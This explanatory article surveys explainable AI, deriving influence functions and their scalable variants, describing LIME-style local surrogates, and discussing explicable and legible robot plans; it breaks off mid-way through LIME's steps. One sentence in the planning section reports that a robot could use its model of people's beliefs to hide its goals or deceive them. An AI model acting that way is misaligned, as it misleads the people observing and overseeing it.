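# Explaining AI decisions by tracing training data, fitting local surrogates and planning what people expect

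## What can be asked about an AI decision

Explainable AI is the branch of research that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. It covers systems as different as loan-scoring software and delivery robots. Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan, and a delivery robot in an office turns away from the short corridor to the mail room and takes a longer one. The applicant and an office worker watching the robot would both like to know why.

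They may want different things from an answer. The applicant may want to know which past loans led the software to refuse someone like her, or whether her own income, debts or postcode made the difference. The office worker wants to know why the robot took this route rather than the one he expected. Researchers have built separate methods for these questions, and answering one usually doesn't answer the others.

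### The loan: training data and features

The bank's software contains a model, a mathematical function that takes in facts about an applicant and outputs a number, here the probability that she will repay. Each of these facts is called a feature. The model also has parameters, adjustable numbers that determine how it combines the features. A simple credit model may have a few dozen parameters, and a large neural network has billions. A training program sets the parameters using training examples, in this case past loans whose outcomes the bank already knows.

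To do that the program needs a measure of error, the loss. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what really happened. If the model gave a borrower a 90% chance of repaying and he repaid, the loss is about 0.1; if he defaulted, it is about 2.3. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta)$$

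Here $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are the training examples, $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, and $L$ is the loss on one example. The program usually adjusts the parameters in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss rises or falls as each parameter changes, and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

So the refusal depends on the application and on the parameters, which in turn depend on the past loans. We can ask how the decision would change if the same application had gone to a model trained on different data, or if the same model had received a different application. Koh and Liang (2017) made this distinction in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They observed that earlier work explained how a fixed model arrives at a prediction, whereas they wanted to explain where the model came from. They asked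 the counterfactual question of how the prediction would change if one training example had not been there.

The direct way to find out is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting the example, training the model again and comparing the results. A bank with 50,000 past loans would have to train 50,000 more models to do this for all of them. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining, using gradients and the curvature of the loss, and give each training example an influence score. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual reading of these scores. A larger absolute value means a stronger influence, a positive score means the example reinforces the model's behaviour, and a negative score means it works against that behaviour. A bank could use the list of scores to find a wrongly recorded default that pushed the model towards refusals.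 The list would be less useful to the applicant, since she can hardly change other people's loans.

She would probably rather hear about her own features. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, illustrate this kind of answer with a model that predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation is a short list of weighted features, in which "sneeze" and "headache" count towards flu and "no fatigue" counts against it. The weights come from a local surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one near a single input.

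Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, use a rejected loan as their example of a local question, and contrast it with the global question of which patterns hold in general. The answers can differ, since income may matter most across all the bank's customers while this applicant has ample income and was refused because of one missed payment. An explanation also has to use terms that people understand. A text classifier may work internally on long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, so Ribeiro and his co-authors describe the input by which words are present or absent, whatever features the model really uses.

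Tracing and feature weighting look like different trades, but Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that they share most of their techniques. Researchers in both camps remove something and watch the output, or compute gradients, or fit a linear approximation. Deleting a training example and retraining corresponds to greying out a patch of an image and running the model again. What differs is the thing they vary, and hence the question they can answer. (The same techniques also apply to a model's internal components, such as single neurons, which is the business of mechanistic interpretability.)

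Ribeiro and his co-authors cite a case that shows how the two answers could be combined. In one medical data set, the patient's identification number correlated heavily with the outcome the model was meant to predict. A list of feature weights would show the number, and a doctor would see at once that something was wrong. Tracing could then help to find the records that led the model to rely on it.

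### The robot: plans, costs and expectations

The robot's detour comes from a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions, called a plan, that reaches a goal at low cost. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) describe the planner's inputs as a starting state, a goal, and a set of actions. Each action has conditions that must hold before the robot can take it, effects on the world, and a cost. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, $C(\pi)=\sum_{a\in\pi}C(a)$, and a plan is optimal if no other plan that reaches the goal costs less. In this literature, "model" can also mean a planning model, which is this description of actions, costs and goal. People usually write it by hand instead of training it from data.

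Suppose the short corridor takes 40 units to cross and the long one 70, but the short corridor has a closed door that the robot cannot open. The robot's planning model therefore has no route through the door, and the plan at 70 is optimal. The office worker has a mental model of the robot in which it can open doors, so he expects it to take the short corridor. The detour makes no sense to him even though the planner worked correctly. Sreedharan and his co-authors make the general point with a toddler who plays an optimal chess move, which surprises us because it does not fit what we believe about toddlers. An explanation of a plan therefore has to start from what a particular observer believes, which is not necessary for an influence score or a feature weight.

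Sometimes it is better to change a decision than to explain it. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) describes a robot that has to darken a bright room. It can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot cannot move about easily, breaking the bulbs may take the least effort, but few people in the room would be satisfied with a good explanation. The paper proposes that the planner weigh the effort a plan takes against its distance from the plan a person would expect. A plan is explicable if it is close to what the person expects.

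In that setting the person knows the goal because they set it, but often an observer doesn't know it. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, consider a robot hand that reaches for one of two objects standing near each other. Anyone who knew the target would expect a straight reach, but for much of the way that motion is consistent with either object. A reach that bends away from the wrong object looks odder but lets the observer identify the target sooner. Such motion is called legible, and a plan is likewise legible if its early steps let the observer infer the goal. The terminology is not settled, and Zhang, Sreedharan and their co-authors treat what they call "predictability" as the counterpart of legibility in the work on motion.

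### Explaining a decision or making a different one

Tracing and surrogates are applied after the decision and don't change it. If the feature weights are wrong, the loan is still refused and the applicant is left with a false belief about why. A biased planner, which prefers expected or readable plans, changes the decision itself, and the plan it chooses may be worse by the robot's own measure. The delivery robot might go up to the door and wait for someone to open it, with a plan cost of 90 instead of 70. The office worker would then see what he expected, but he would go on believing that the robot opens doors.

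The alternative is to tell him about the door. Researchers call this model reconciliation, which means explaining a plan by correcting the observer's model until the plan makes sense. Sreedharan and his co-authors treat conforming to expectations and explaining as two strategies for the same problem, and a planner can mix them. They add that a robot could use its estimate of what people believe about it to hide its goals or to deceive. So a plan that matches an observer's expectations is weak evidence that the observer has understood anything.

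A bank could similarly use a model simple enough to read instead of a complex one that needs explaining afterwards. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for this. But Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, answer that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language models. Many researchers read its weights as an explanation until experiments cast doubt on the practice.

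These lines of work have separate origins. Hampel (1974) studied essentially the first derivative of a statistical estimate, which shows how sensitive the estimate is to small changes in the data, in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*. Legible robot motion became a formal aim in March 2013, when Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) proposed mathematical models of what an observer infers in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*. Most of the founding papers then appeared within sixteen months. The work on explicable plans came out in November 2015 and the local surrogates of Ribeiro and his co-authors in February 2016. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* followed in January 2017, and Koh and Liang brought influence functions to modern machine learning that March.

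### Faithful, convincing and useful

Suppose the bank tells the applicant that it refused her because she has no collateral. She may find this explanation convincing even if it is not faithful, meaning that it does not describe what the system actually computes. Sreedharan and his co-authors suggest that she could check by producing collateral. If the explanation is faithful, the refusal should then turn into an approval, so a second refusal would show that it was unfaithful.

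Jacovi and Goldberg, who call convincing explanations "plausible", complain that researchers often confuse plausibility with faithfulness. An explanation can have either property without the other. A program trained to imitate explanations people wrote will tend to produce convincing ones, but nothing in its construction ties them to the model's computation. They think a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. For instance, a judge might see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and take the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning.

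An explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that answers questions and highlights the words that supposedly mattered. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the silly ones, so they do better at their task, even though every highlight is false as a description of the model.

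*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes to test faithfulness by how well an observer predicts what the model will do on related inputs, with and without the explanation. This doesn't contradict the previous point, because the right answer to the question plays no part in the test, and random highlights would give little help in predicting the model's behavior. The test does depend on the assumption that models that behave alike also reason alike. Without it, an explanation can predict a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model gets them. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rest on a similar assumption, which they do not endorse.

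They also doubt that complete faithfulness is attainable. An explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so for some inputs it will diverge from the model. It makes more sense to ask how faithful a method is, on which models and for which inputs. In practice, "faithful" means slightly different things for different methods. An influence score is faithful if it matches the effect of removing the example, a surrogate is faithful if it matches the complex model near the input, and an explanation of a plan is faithful if it is true of the robot's own planning model.

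A faithful explanation of a model doesn't show that the model is right about the world. Suppose the bank's model lowers the score of everyone in one postcode and the explanation reports this. The explanation is faithful, but it doesn't show whether living there is related to repaying loans. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) gives a strong argument for this. Suppose two models match a phenomenon's outputs perfectly, but only one shares the phenomenon's inner structure. Both are fully accurate and both can be explained faithfully, so accuracy and faithfulness together can't identify the model with the right structure.

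### What each kind of evidence can establish

A proof shows what a method computes under certain assumptions. The influence formula, for example, approximates leave-one-out retraining when the loss has a single lowest point and training has reached it. Neural networks generally meet neither condition. We still know from the mathematics what the formula was designed to approximate, but we have to test how far off it is for a given network.

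Tests on models can settle some of that without human participants. A researcher can retrain without an example and compare the result with the influence score, or build a model whose workings she knows and check whether a surrogate recovers them. Such tests give the most direct evidence on faithfulness, provided that the explanation could have failed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) sets that condition and cites a 2018 finding that some explanation methods give the same output after the model's parameters are replaced with random numbers, so they cannot be explaining anything the model learned. Passing a test is less decisive than failing one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. Researchers therefore use indirect measures of faithfulness, which rest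 on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models.

Testing whether people understand an explanation, or make better decisions with it, requires experiments with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish experiments in which lay people do simplified tasks from those in which experts do their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses. Simplified tasks are cheaper and allow more participants. Researchers can ask participants which of two explanations they prefer, what output they predict from the explanation, or what would have to change for the output to change. Real tasks give stronger evidence that an explanation serves its purpose, and for these Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing it with explanations written by humans. Participants cannot certify by inspection that an explanation is faithful to the model because, as Jacovi and Goldberg remark, if they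 understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation.

Plans are a partial exception to this division of labour. Whether a route is expected, or a reaching motion reveals its target, depends on the observers, so an experiment with people measures these properties directly. A simulation can only show that a plan is explicable to the observer the programmer assumed.

Observing systems in use shows which explanations people receive, what they do with them, and what goes wrong that no experimenter thought of. Sreedharan and his co-authors recall reports that Facebook, after showing some users a video of a Black man, asked whether they wanted to see more videos of primates. The prompt exposed a failure that might have gone unnoticed for a long time if the system had silently adjusted the users' feeds. But field evidence rarely comes with a comparison group. If complaints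 fall after a bank starts sending out feature weights, the weights may have helped, or the bank may have begun to approve more loans.

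## Theory: tracing a prediction to training examples

Koh and Liang avoid leave-one-out retraining by working out how fast the prediction would change if one of the bank's past loans had slightly more or less weight in training. The bank can compute that rate from the model it already has. Multiplying the rate by the loan's full weight gives an estimate of how deleting the loan would change the prediction.

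### From one example's weight to the test loss

Write $R(\theta)$ for the average training loss and $\hat\theta$ for the parameters that minimise it. Now add a small extra weight $\epsilon$ to one training example $z$:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)$$

With $\epsilon = 0$ this is ordinary training. With $\epsilon = -1/n$ the extra term cancels the example's share of the average, which is the same as deleting it. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

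$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

Let $\Delta = \hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta$ be the distance the parameters have moved. When $\Delta$ is small, the gradient at the new point is roughly the gradient at the old point plus the curvature times $\Delta$. The curvature of $R$ is the Hessian $H$, the matrix of its second derivatives. This gives

$$\big[\nabla R(\hat\theta) + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\big] + \big[H + \epsilon \nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta)\big]\Delta \approx 0$$

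The term $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero because training ended at a minimum. The product of $\epsilon$, $\nabla^2 L$ and $\Delta$ is small twice over, so Koh and Liang drop it. What remains is $H\Delta \approx -\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, or

$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The last step goes from the parameters to the prediction. By the chain rule, the loss on a test case $z_{\text{test}}$ changes at the rate $-\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. Deleting the example multiplies this by $-1/n$:

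$$L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The two minus signs have cancelled, which often causes confusion. Koh and Liang define influence as the effect of adding weight to a training example, so a helpful example has a negative value because giving it more weight lowers the test loss. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, define it as the effect of removing the example, which flips the sign. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) and the right-hand side above also use the flipped sign. For the refused applicant, whose true outcome nobody knows, the bank could measure the loss on the outcome "defaults". A positive score would then mark a past loan that pushed the model towards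 refusal.

The gradient $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ describes how the training example pulls on the parameters. The pull is strong when the model fits the example badly and close to zero when the model already assigns high probability to the right answer. Deng and colleagues list this among the method's known difficulties, since examples that the model predicts confidently rank as uninfluential even though the model may be confident because it learned from them. The gradient on the test case shows which parameter changes matter for this prediction. The inverse Hessian converts the training example's pull into a change in the parameters. In a direction where the training loss curves steeply, the other examples hold the parameters in place, while in a nearly flat direction a weak pull moves them a long way.

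Koh and Liang use a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s to show what the Hessian adds. If they leave it out when the test image is a 7, every 7 in the training data counts as helpful and every 1 as harmful, because pixel values are never negative. With the Hessian, many of the 7s are harmful, because a 7 drawn very differently from the test image makes the model less likely to classify that image as a 7.

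The derivation also covers correcting a record. If the bank replaces a false default $z$ with the true repayment $z'$, the estimated effect uses $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta) - \nabla L(z',\hat\theta)$ in place of $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. Someone auditing a data set often cares more about the effect of correcting a record than the effect of deleting it.

### A mean of three numbers

Suppose a model has a single parameter, $\theta$, that summarises the data 2, 4 and 9. The loss for a data point $z$ is half the squared error, $L(z,\theta) = \tfrac12(z-\theta)^2$. The best fit is the mean, 5. Without the 9, it would be 3, the mean of 2 and 4.

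The gradient of the loss on the 9 is $\theta - 9 = -4$. The second derivative of this loss is 1 everywhere, so $H = 1$. The formula therefore predicts that $\theta$ moves by $\tfrac13 \times (-4) = -1.33$, to 3.67 instead of 3.

Now let the test value be 3. Its loss is $\tfrac12(5-3)^2 = 2$ before the deletion and 0 after it. The gradient on the test value is $5 - 3 = 2$, so the formula predicts a change of $2 \times (-1.33) = -2.67$. This would make the loss negative, which is impossible for a squared error.

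The prediction of 2.67 contains two errors in opposite directions. The first is that it ignores the 9's share of the curvature, a term Koh and Liang dropped. Deleting the 9 removes that share, which leaves a curvature of $1 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac23$, and dividing $-1.33$ by $\tfrac23$ gives the correct movement of $-2$. The second is that it follows the slope of the test loss at 5 in a straight line, whereas the true curve flattens out towards 3. With the correct movement, the straight line would have predicted a fall of 4, so the first error partly offsets the second.

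Both errors shrink as the data grow. Deleting an example $z$ moves the mean by $(z-\hat\theta)/(n-1)$ in size, while the formula predicts $(z-\hat\theta)/n$. With a hundred copies each of 2, 4 and 9, deleting one 9 moves the mean by 0.01338 and the formula predicts 0.01333. The loss curve is nearly straight over such a short distance, so the true and predicted falls in the test loss are both 0.0267. The approximation is this close only if no single example supplies much of the curvature. If one borrower in 50,000 has a rare occupation and the model has a parameter for it, then for that parameter, removing him is like removing the 9 from the original three numbers, however many ordinary loans are in the data.

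### Where neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation needs a true minimum, where $\nabla R(\hat\theta) = 0$, and an invertible Hessian, so that each pull produces only one movement. Koh and Liang guarantee both by assuming that the training loss is smooth and strictly convex, so it has a single lowest point. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets these conditions.

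A neural network often has more parameters than training examples, and many settings of the parameters then fit the data equally well. The loss is flat along the directions that connect these settings, so the curvature is zero and the formula divides by zero. The loss may curve downwards in other directions, where the formula can give a movement of the wrong sign. Engineers also stop training early, to save computing time or to keep the model from memorising its data. The gradient is then not zero, so the term that should have vanished stays in the equation. Some networks have kinks where the second derivative does not exist, although Koh and Liang found that they could smooth a kink for the influence calculation without changing the trained model.

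The usual fix for flat and downward directions is damping, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, replacing $H$ with $H + \lambda I$. This shrinks every estimated movement. In the example with three numbers, $\lambda = 0.5$ would reduce the predicted movement from 1.33 to 0.89. Deng and colleagues note that there is no clear ground truth for choosing $\lambda$, and that too small a value can make the scores much less accurate.

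A second repair replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix

$$G = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n J_i^\top H_{y,i}\, J_i$$

Here $J_i$ describes how the network's outputs on example $i$ change with the parameters, and $H_{y,i}$ is the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. The matrix $G$ ignores the curvature of the network itself. For common losses it has no negative eigenvalues, so adding the damping term $\lambda I$ always makes it invertible. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses this damped matrix, $G + \lambda I$. These changes make the calculation possible, but it is no longer obvious what the resulting number estimates.

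### What the score measures instead

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the difference between the result of leave-one-out retraining and the computed influence score into five parts.

The *warm-start gap* arises because retraining normally starts from fresh parameters, while the formula covers only the neighbourhood of the trained ones. If the loss is bowl-shaped, both lead to the same minimum, but a network with many minima may end up in a different one. The *proximity gap* comes from damping, which in effect penalizes moving away from the trained parameters. The *non-convergence gap* appears when training stopped early. Retraining then also trains the model for longer, and much of the resulting change may be unrelated to the deleted example. Bae and colleagues regard this part as a nuisance and think the influence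 score is arguably more useful without it. The remaining two parts are calculation errors. *Linearization error* is the straight-line error from the example with three numbers, and *solver error* arises because programs only approximate the product with the inverse Hessian.

They then define a quantity that leaves out the three gaps, the proximal Bregman response function:

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),\,f(\theta^s,x_i)\big) \;-\; \epsilon L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2$$

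In this formula, $\theta^s$ is the network's parameters when training stopped, $f$ is its outputs, and a positive $\epsilon$ reduces the weight on $z$. The Bregman divergence $D_i$ measures how far the new output on example $i$ is from the old one. When the loss is half the squared error, $D_i$ is half the squared distance between the two outputs. The formula gives the parameters the model would have if it had to fit $z$ less well while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they were.

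This change of objective repairs the derivation. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, neither penalty is ever negative, and both are zero at $\theta^s$. The trained parameters therefore minimize the new objective no matter when training stopped, and the curvature there is exactly $G + \lambda I$. *Steering by Influence* (2026) thus describes the damped Gauss-Newton score as the exact influence on a different object, while others had treated it as an approximate influence on the original one. For the three numbers with no damping, the old and new objectives agree, and both give 3 after the 9 is removed.

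To measure the five parts, Bae and colleagues trained networks of several types, deleted 20 random training examples one at a time, and compared the networks' outputs after each step. In logistic regression, all five parts were small. In the neural networks, the three gaps dominated, and for most networks the two calculation errors were at least ten times smaller. In a small language model, early stopping contributed most. Stronger damping reduced the calculation errors but widened the proximity gap, and deleting more examples at once sharply increased the linearization error.

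The table gives the correlation between influence scores and the actual change in test loss for networks that classify handwritten digits. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
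| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The individual figures are rough because there were so few deletions, and the rankings of examples agreed less closely in places (0.52 for LeNet in the last column). Still, the contrast between the columns is too large to be chance. Koh and Liang had earlier reported a correlation of 0.86 for a small network that had not converged, but they retrained from the trained parameters and looked only at the 100 most influential examples.

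A high correlation in the last column shows that the linear approximation and the solver add little error, because the score is the derivative of the response measured there. It doesn't show that this response is what anyone wanted to know. Bae and colleagues argue that the usual purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples, do not depend on exact retraining. This seems right for a bank looking for misrecorded defaults, because it wants to know which loans the present model depends on. But the claim "without this loan she would have been approved" is about a retrained model, and the score offers much weaker support for that claim.

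### Gradient similarity and differentiating through training

A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang never write it down. They compute $s = H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$ once for each prediction, and then need only the gradient of each training example and its inner product with $s$. To find $s$ they can use the series $H^{-1}v = v + (I-H)v + (I-H)^2v + \dots$, which works if the loss is scaled so that no curvature exceeds 1. Each term requires multiplying the Hessian by a vector, which for a single training example takes about as much computation as a gradient. For language models with billions of parameters and enormous training sets, even this method usually requires too much computation.

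The simplest shortcut drops the curvature. A training step on $z$ with step size $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla L(z,\theta)$, and to first order the test loss falls by $\eta$ times the inner product of the two gradients. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, add up these falls over the course of training and call the result TracIn:

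$$\text{TracIn}(z,z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla L(z,\theta_t)^\top \nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_t)$$

Ideally the sum runs over every step that used $z$. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that this assumes one example per step and no momentum, which is impractical. Real implementations sum over a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, and often over selected layers. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that they in effect assume each example came up once between checkpoints. It also reports that unusual examples with very large gradients get inflated scores, so some researchers divide each gradient by its length first. The crudest version, often called GradSim, uses a single checkpoint. It amounts to setting $H$ to the identity matrix, which made every 7 look helpful.

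TracIn doesn't require a minimum or an invertible Hessian. In exchange it gives up the counterfactual, since it credits an example with the fall in loss at its own step and ignores how later steps would have made up for its absence. Methods that differentiate through training keep track of this. For plain gradient descent on all the data, let $s_t$ be the rate at which the parameters after step $t$ respond to extra weight on $z$. Then

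$$s_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\,s_t - \eta\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

The factor $(I - \eta H_t)$ carries the example's earlier influence through the next step. Without it, a sum of gradients remains, much as in TracIn. If training continues to a minimum where $s$ stops changing, the equation gives $s = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, which is Koh and Liang's formula. TracIn and the influence function are therefore two simplifications of the same calculation.

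Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *dattri-LLM* that SOURCE approximates this propagation through later updates. They also mention a variant for AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each step using a running record of past gradients. MAGIC likewise differentiates through the optimizer's steps. The approach needs information from the training run, which someone with only the finished model lacks. Sindlinger and colleagues grant that SOURCE and MAGIC should agree more closely with leave-one-out retraining, but left both out of their comparison because they scale poorly to many predictions.

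### Simplified curvature and compressed gradients

Kronecker-factored curvature (K-FAC) keeps the Hessian but simplifies its form. In a linear layer, the gradient for one token (a word or piece of a word) is the product of the layer's inputs and the error signals that come back from its outputs. K-FAC treats the two as statistically independent. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and a curvature matrix with a trillion entries. K-FAC replaces this matrix with two matrices of a million entries each, one for the inputs and one for the error signals, and can invert them separately. It also ignores curvature between layers. The refined version, EK-FAC, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds and re-estimates the curvature along each.

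Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, object that the error from this imposed form remains however much data is used to fit it. EK-FAC also covers only linear and convolutional layers, so by their account it leaves out attention and normalization layers. The computation needed to prepare it grows with the cube of a layer's width and is worthwhile mainly for tracing many predictions. A method called ASTRA starts from EK-FAC and corrects it step by step, which takes hundreds of further updates for each prediction.

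Other methods shrink the gradients themselves. *TRAK* (2023) multiplies each gradient by a matrix of random numbers, which can reduce 300 million entries to about a thousand. Such random projections preserve inner products well with high probability. The matrix would fill more than a terabyte, so the program generates its entries when it needs them and never stores them. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) writes the scores as

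$$\tau(z_{\text{test}}) = \phi(z_{\text{test}})^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top Q$$

Here $\phi(z_{\text{test}})$ is the compressed gradient of the prediction, $\Phi$ stacks the compressed gradients of all training examples, and $Q$ gives each training example an additional weight. The matrix $(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}$ replaces the inverse Hessian, but has a thousand rows instead of 300 million. TRAK treats the network as linear around its trained parameters and averages the scores over several models trained on random subsets of the data.

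TrackStar applies compression to the data from a language model's main training phase. It builds its curvature matrix from the compressed gradients of training examples and queries (the predictions to be traced), and corrects for how the optimizer rescales steps. Kreer and colleagues report that it handled a model with 8 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens of text without sampling the data. An index of compressed gradients for such a collection can take up to 87 terabytes. These methods lose detail because they correct for curvature only within the compressed space.

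### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer and colleagues do without the Hessian altogether. They replace the single trained model with a cloud of slightly different ones. A sampling program starts at the trained parameters and takes gradient steps with added random noise, while a penalty of strength $\gamma$ pulls it back towards the start. At each stop it records the loss on every training example and every query. The influence is then

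$$\text{BIF}_\gamma(z,z_{\text{test}}) = -\,\text{Cov}_\gamma\big(L(z,\theta),\,L(z_{\text{test}},\theta)\big)$$

If the losses on a past loan and on the applicant rise and fall together across the cloud, their covariance is positive, and giving the loan more weight would lower the applicant's loss. This follows from a standard result in statistical physics, that the average test loss over the cloud changes with an example's weight at a rate of minus that covariance. The sign convention is Koh and Liang's, so helpful examples have negative values.

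For the three numbers, without the extra penalty, the cloud is a bell curve centred on 5 with a variance of one third. The predicted fall in the test loss is 2.61, and the classical formula gives 2.67. The difference comes from the curvature of the two losses, which the classical formula ignores. Kreer and colleagues prove that for well-behaved models the leading term of their score is the damped influence function. Their proof approximates the cloud by a bell curve, which they say is invalid for neural networks.

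Kreer and colleagues presented the method at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. To test it, they retrained an image classifier with about 2 million parameters on many random subsets of its data and checked how well each method's scores predicted the resulting losses. Their method matched EK-FAC within the margin of error and did somewhat better on small data sets. Both beat TRAK and GradSim, but EK-FAC was about five times faster at this size. EK-FAC was more accurate on a language model with 14 million parameters, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling in language models.

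The advantage of the Bayesian method appears in larger models. On the largest language models in the comparison, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC at tracing 18 prompts to 400 training texts. Accuracy at that scale is unknown, because retraining the models to measure it would have taken too much computation. The method also scores pairs of tokens with little extra computation, and links words to their translations, such as "She" to the French "elle".

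Its main weakness is the sampling. The usual guarantees for the sampler may not hold for neural networks, and how to choose $\gamma$ and the other settings is poorly understood. These settings determine the shape of the cloud, so researchers who choose different settings measure different things. In their conference slides, Kreer and colleagues put the current limits at 50 million tokens and models of about 3 billion parameters.

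### Similarity of internal representations

The approach that needs the least compute also drops gradients. A network turns each text into a list of numbers, and the score is the inner product of the lists for the training example and the query. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) states the underlying assumption that training examples resembling a query probably influenced the answer. But the score doesn't measure how an example changed the model during training. A past loan can resemble the applicant's in every respect without having changed the model, because the model had already learned the same thing from hundreds of other loans.

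Sun and colleagues try to restore the connection with a method called AirRep. They drew 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples each, fine-tuned a small language model on each subset, and recorded its losses. They then trained the network that produces the lists of numbers so that its scores ranked the subsets correctly. In their own tests, AirRep beat the gradient methods with about one-eightieth of the computation per query. But it first requires 10,000 training runs, and its scores rely on patterns learned from those runs, with no derivation to support them when the data or the model is very different.

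### Random seeds and groups of examples

Even a perfect estimate of leave-one-out retraining might not be useful. Neural network training usually starts from random parameters and uses the examples in a random order. If the bank deletes one of 50,000 loans and retrains with a different random seed, the new seed may change the applicant's score more than the deletion does. Sindlinger and colleagues cite this sensitivity as a reason to doubt that leave-one-out retraining is the right thing to estimate.

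One answer is to consider the whole range of models that training could have produced, and how that range shifts without the example. Kreer and colleagues place their method in this line of work because it estimates a shift in an average over many models. Averages are steadier, but they describe the bank's way of training models, not the particular model that refused the applicant.

Most methods score a group of examples by adding up the scores of its members, but Sun and colleagues object that this misses the interactions between them. With the three numbers 2, 4 and 9, deleting the 9 lowers the mean by 2 and deleting the 4 raises it by 0.5, so the sum predicts a fall of 1.5. Deleting both actually lowers the mean by 3. The individual effects are exact here, so approximating single deletions more accurately would not fix the error. More data may not help either, because a group that makes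 up a fixed share of the data grows along with it. Koh and Liang left open how to handle the effect of a whole subpopulation, such as the patients of one hospital. If a bank had entered the same false default under fifty account numbers, each entry might get only a modest score, even if correcting all fifty would turn the refusal into an approval.

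## Theory: explaining one prediction with a local surrogate

To tell the applicant which facts in her application counted against her, the bank can alter the application in many small ways, record the model's output each time, and fit a simple model, the local surrogate, to the results. The bank doesn't need the training data or the original model's parameters to do this.

### LIME

The best-known method of this kind is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME only sends inputs to the model and reads the outputs, so it works on any model. It has five steps:

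1. Simplify the input. The program rewrites the input $x$ as a list of ones, $x'$. In a text, each 1 stands for a word, and in an image for a patch of similar pixels.
2. Perturb it. The program changes random entries to 0 and turns each altered list $z'$ back into a full input $z$, by deleting the words or greying out the patches.
3. Query the model. The program records the output $f(z)$ for each altered input.
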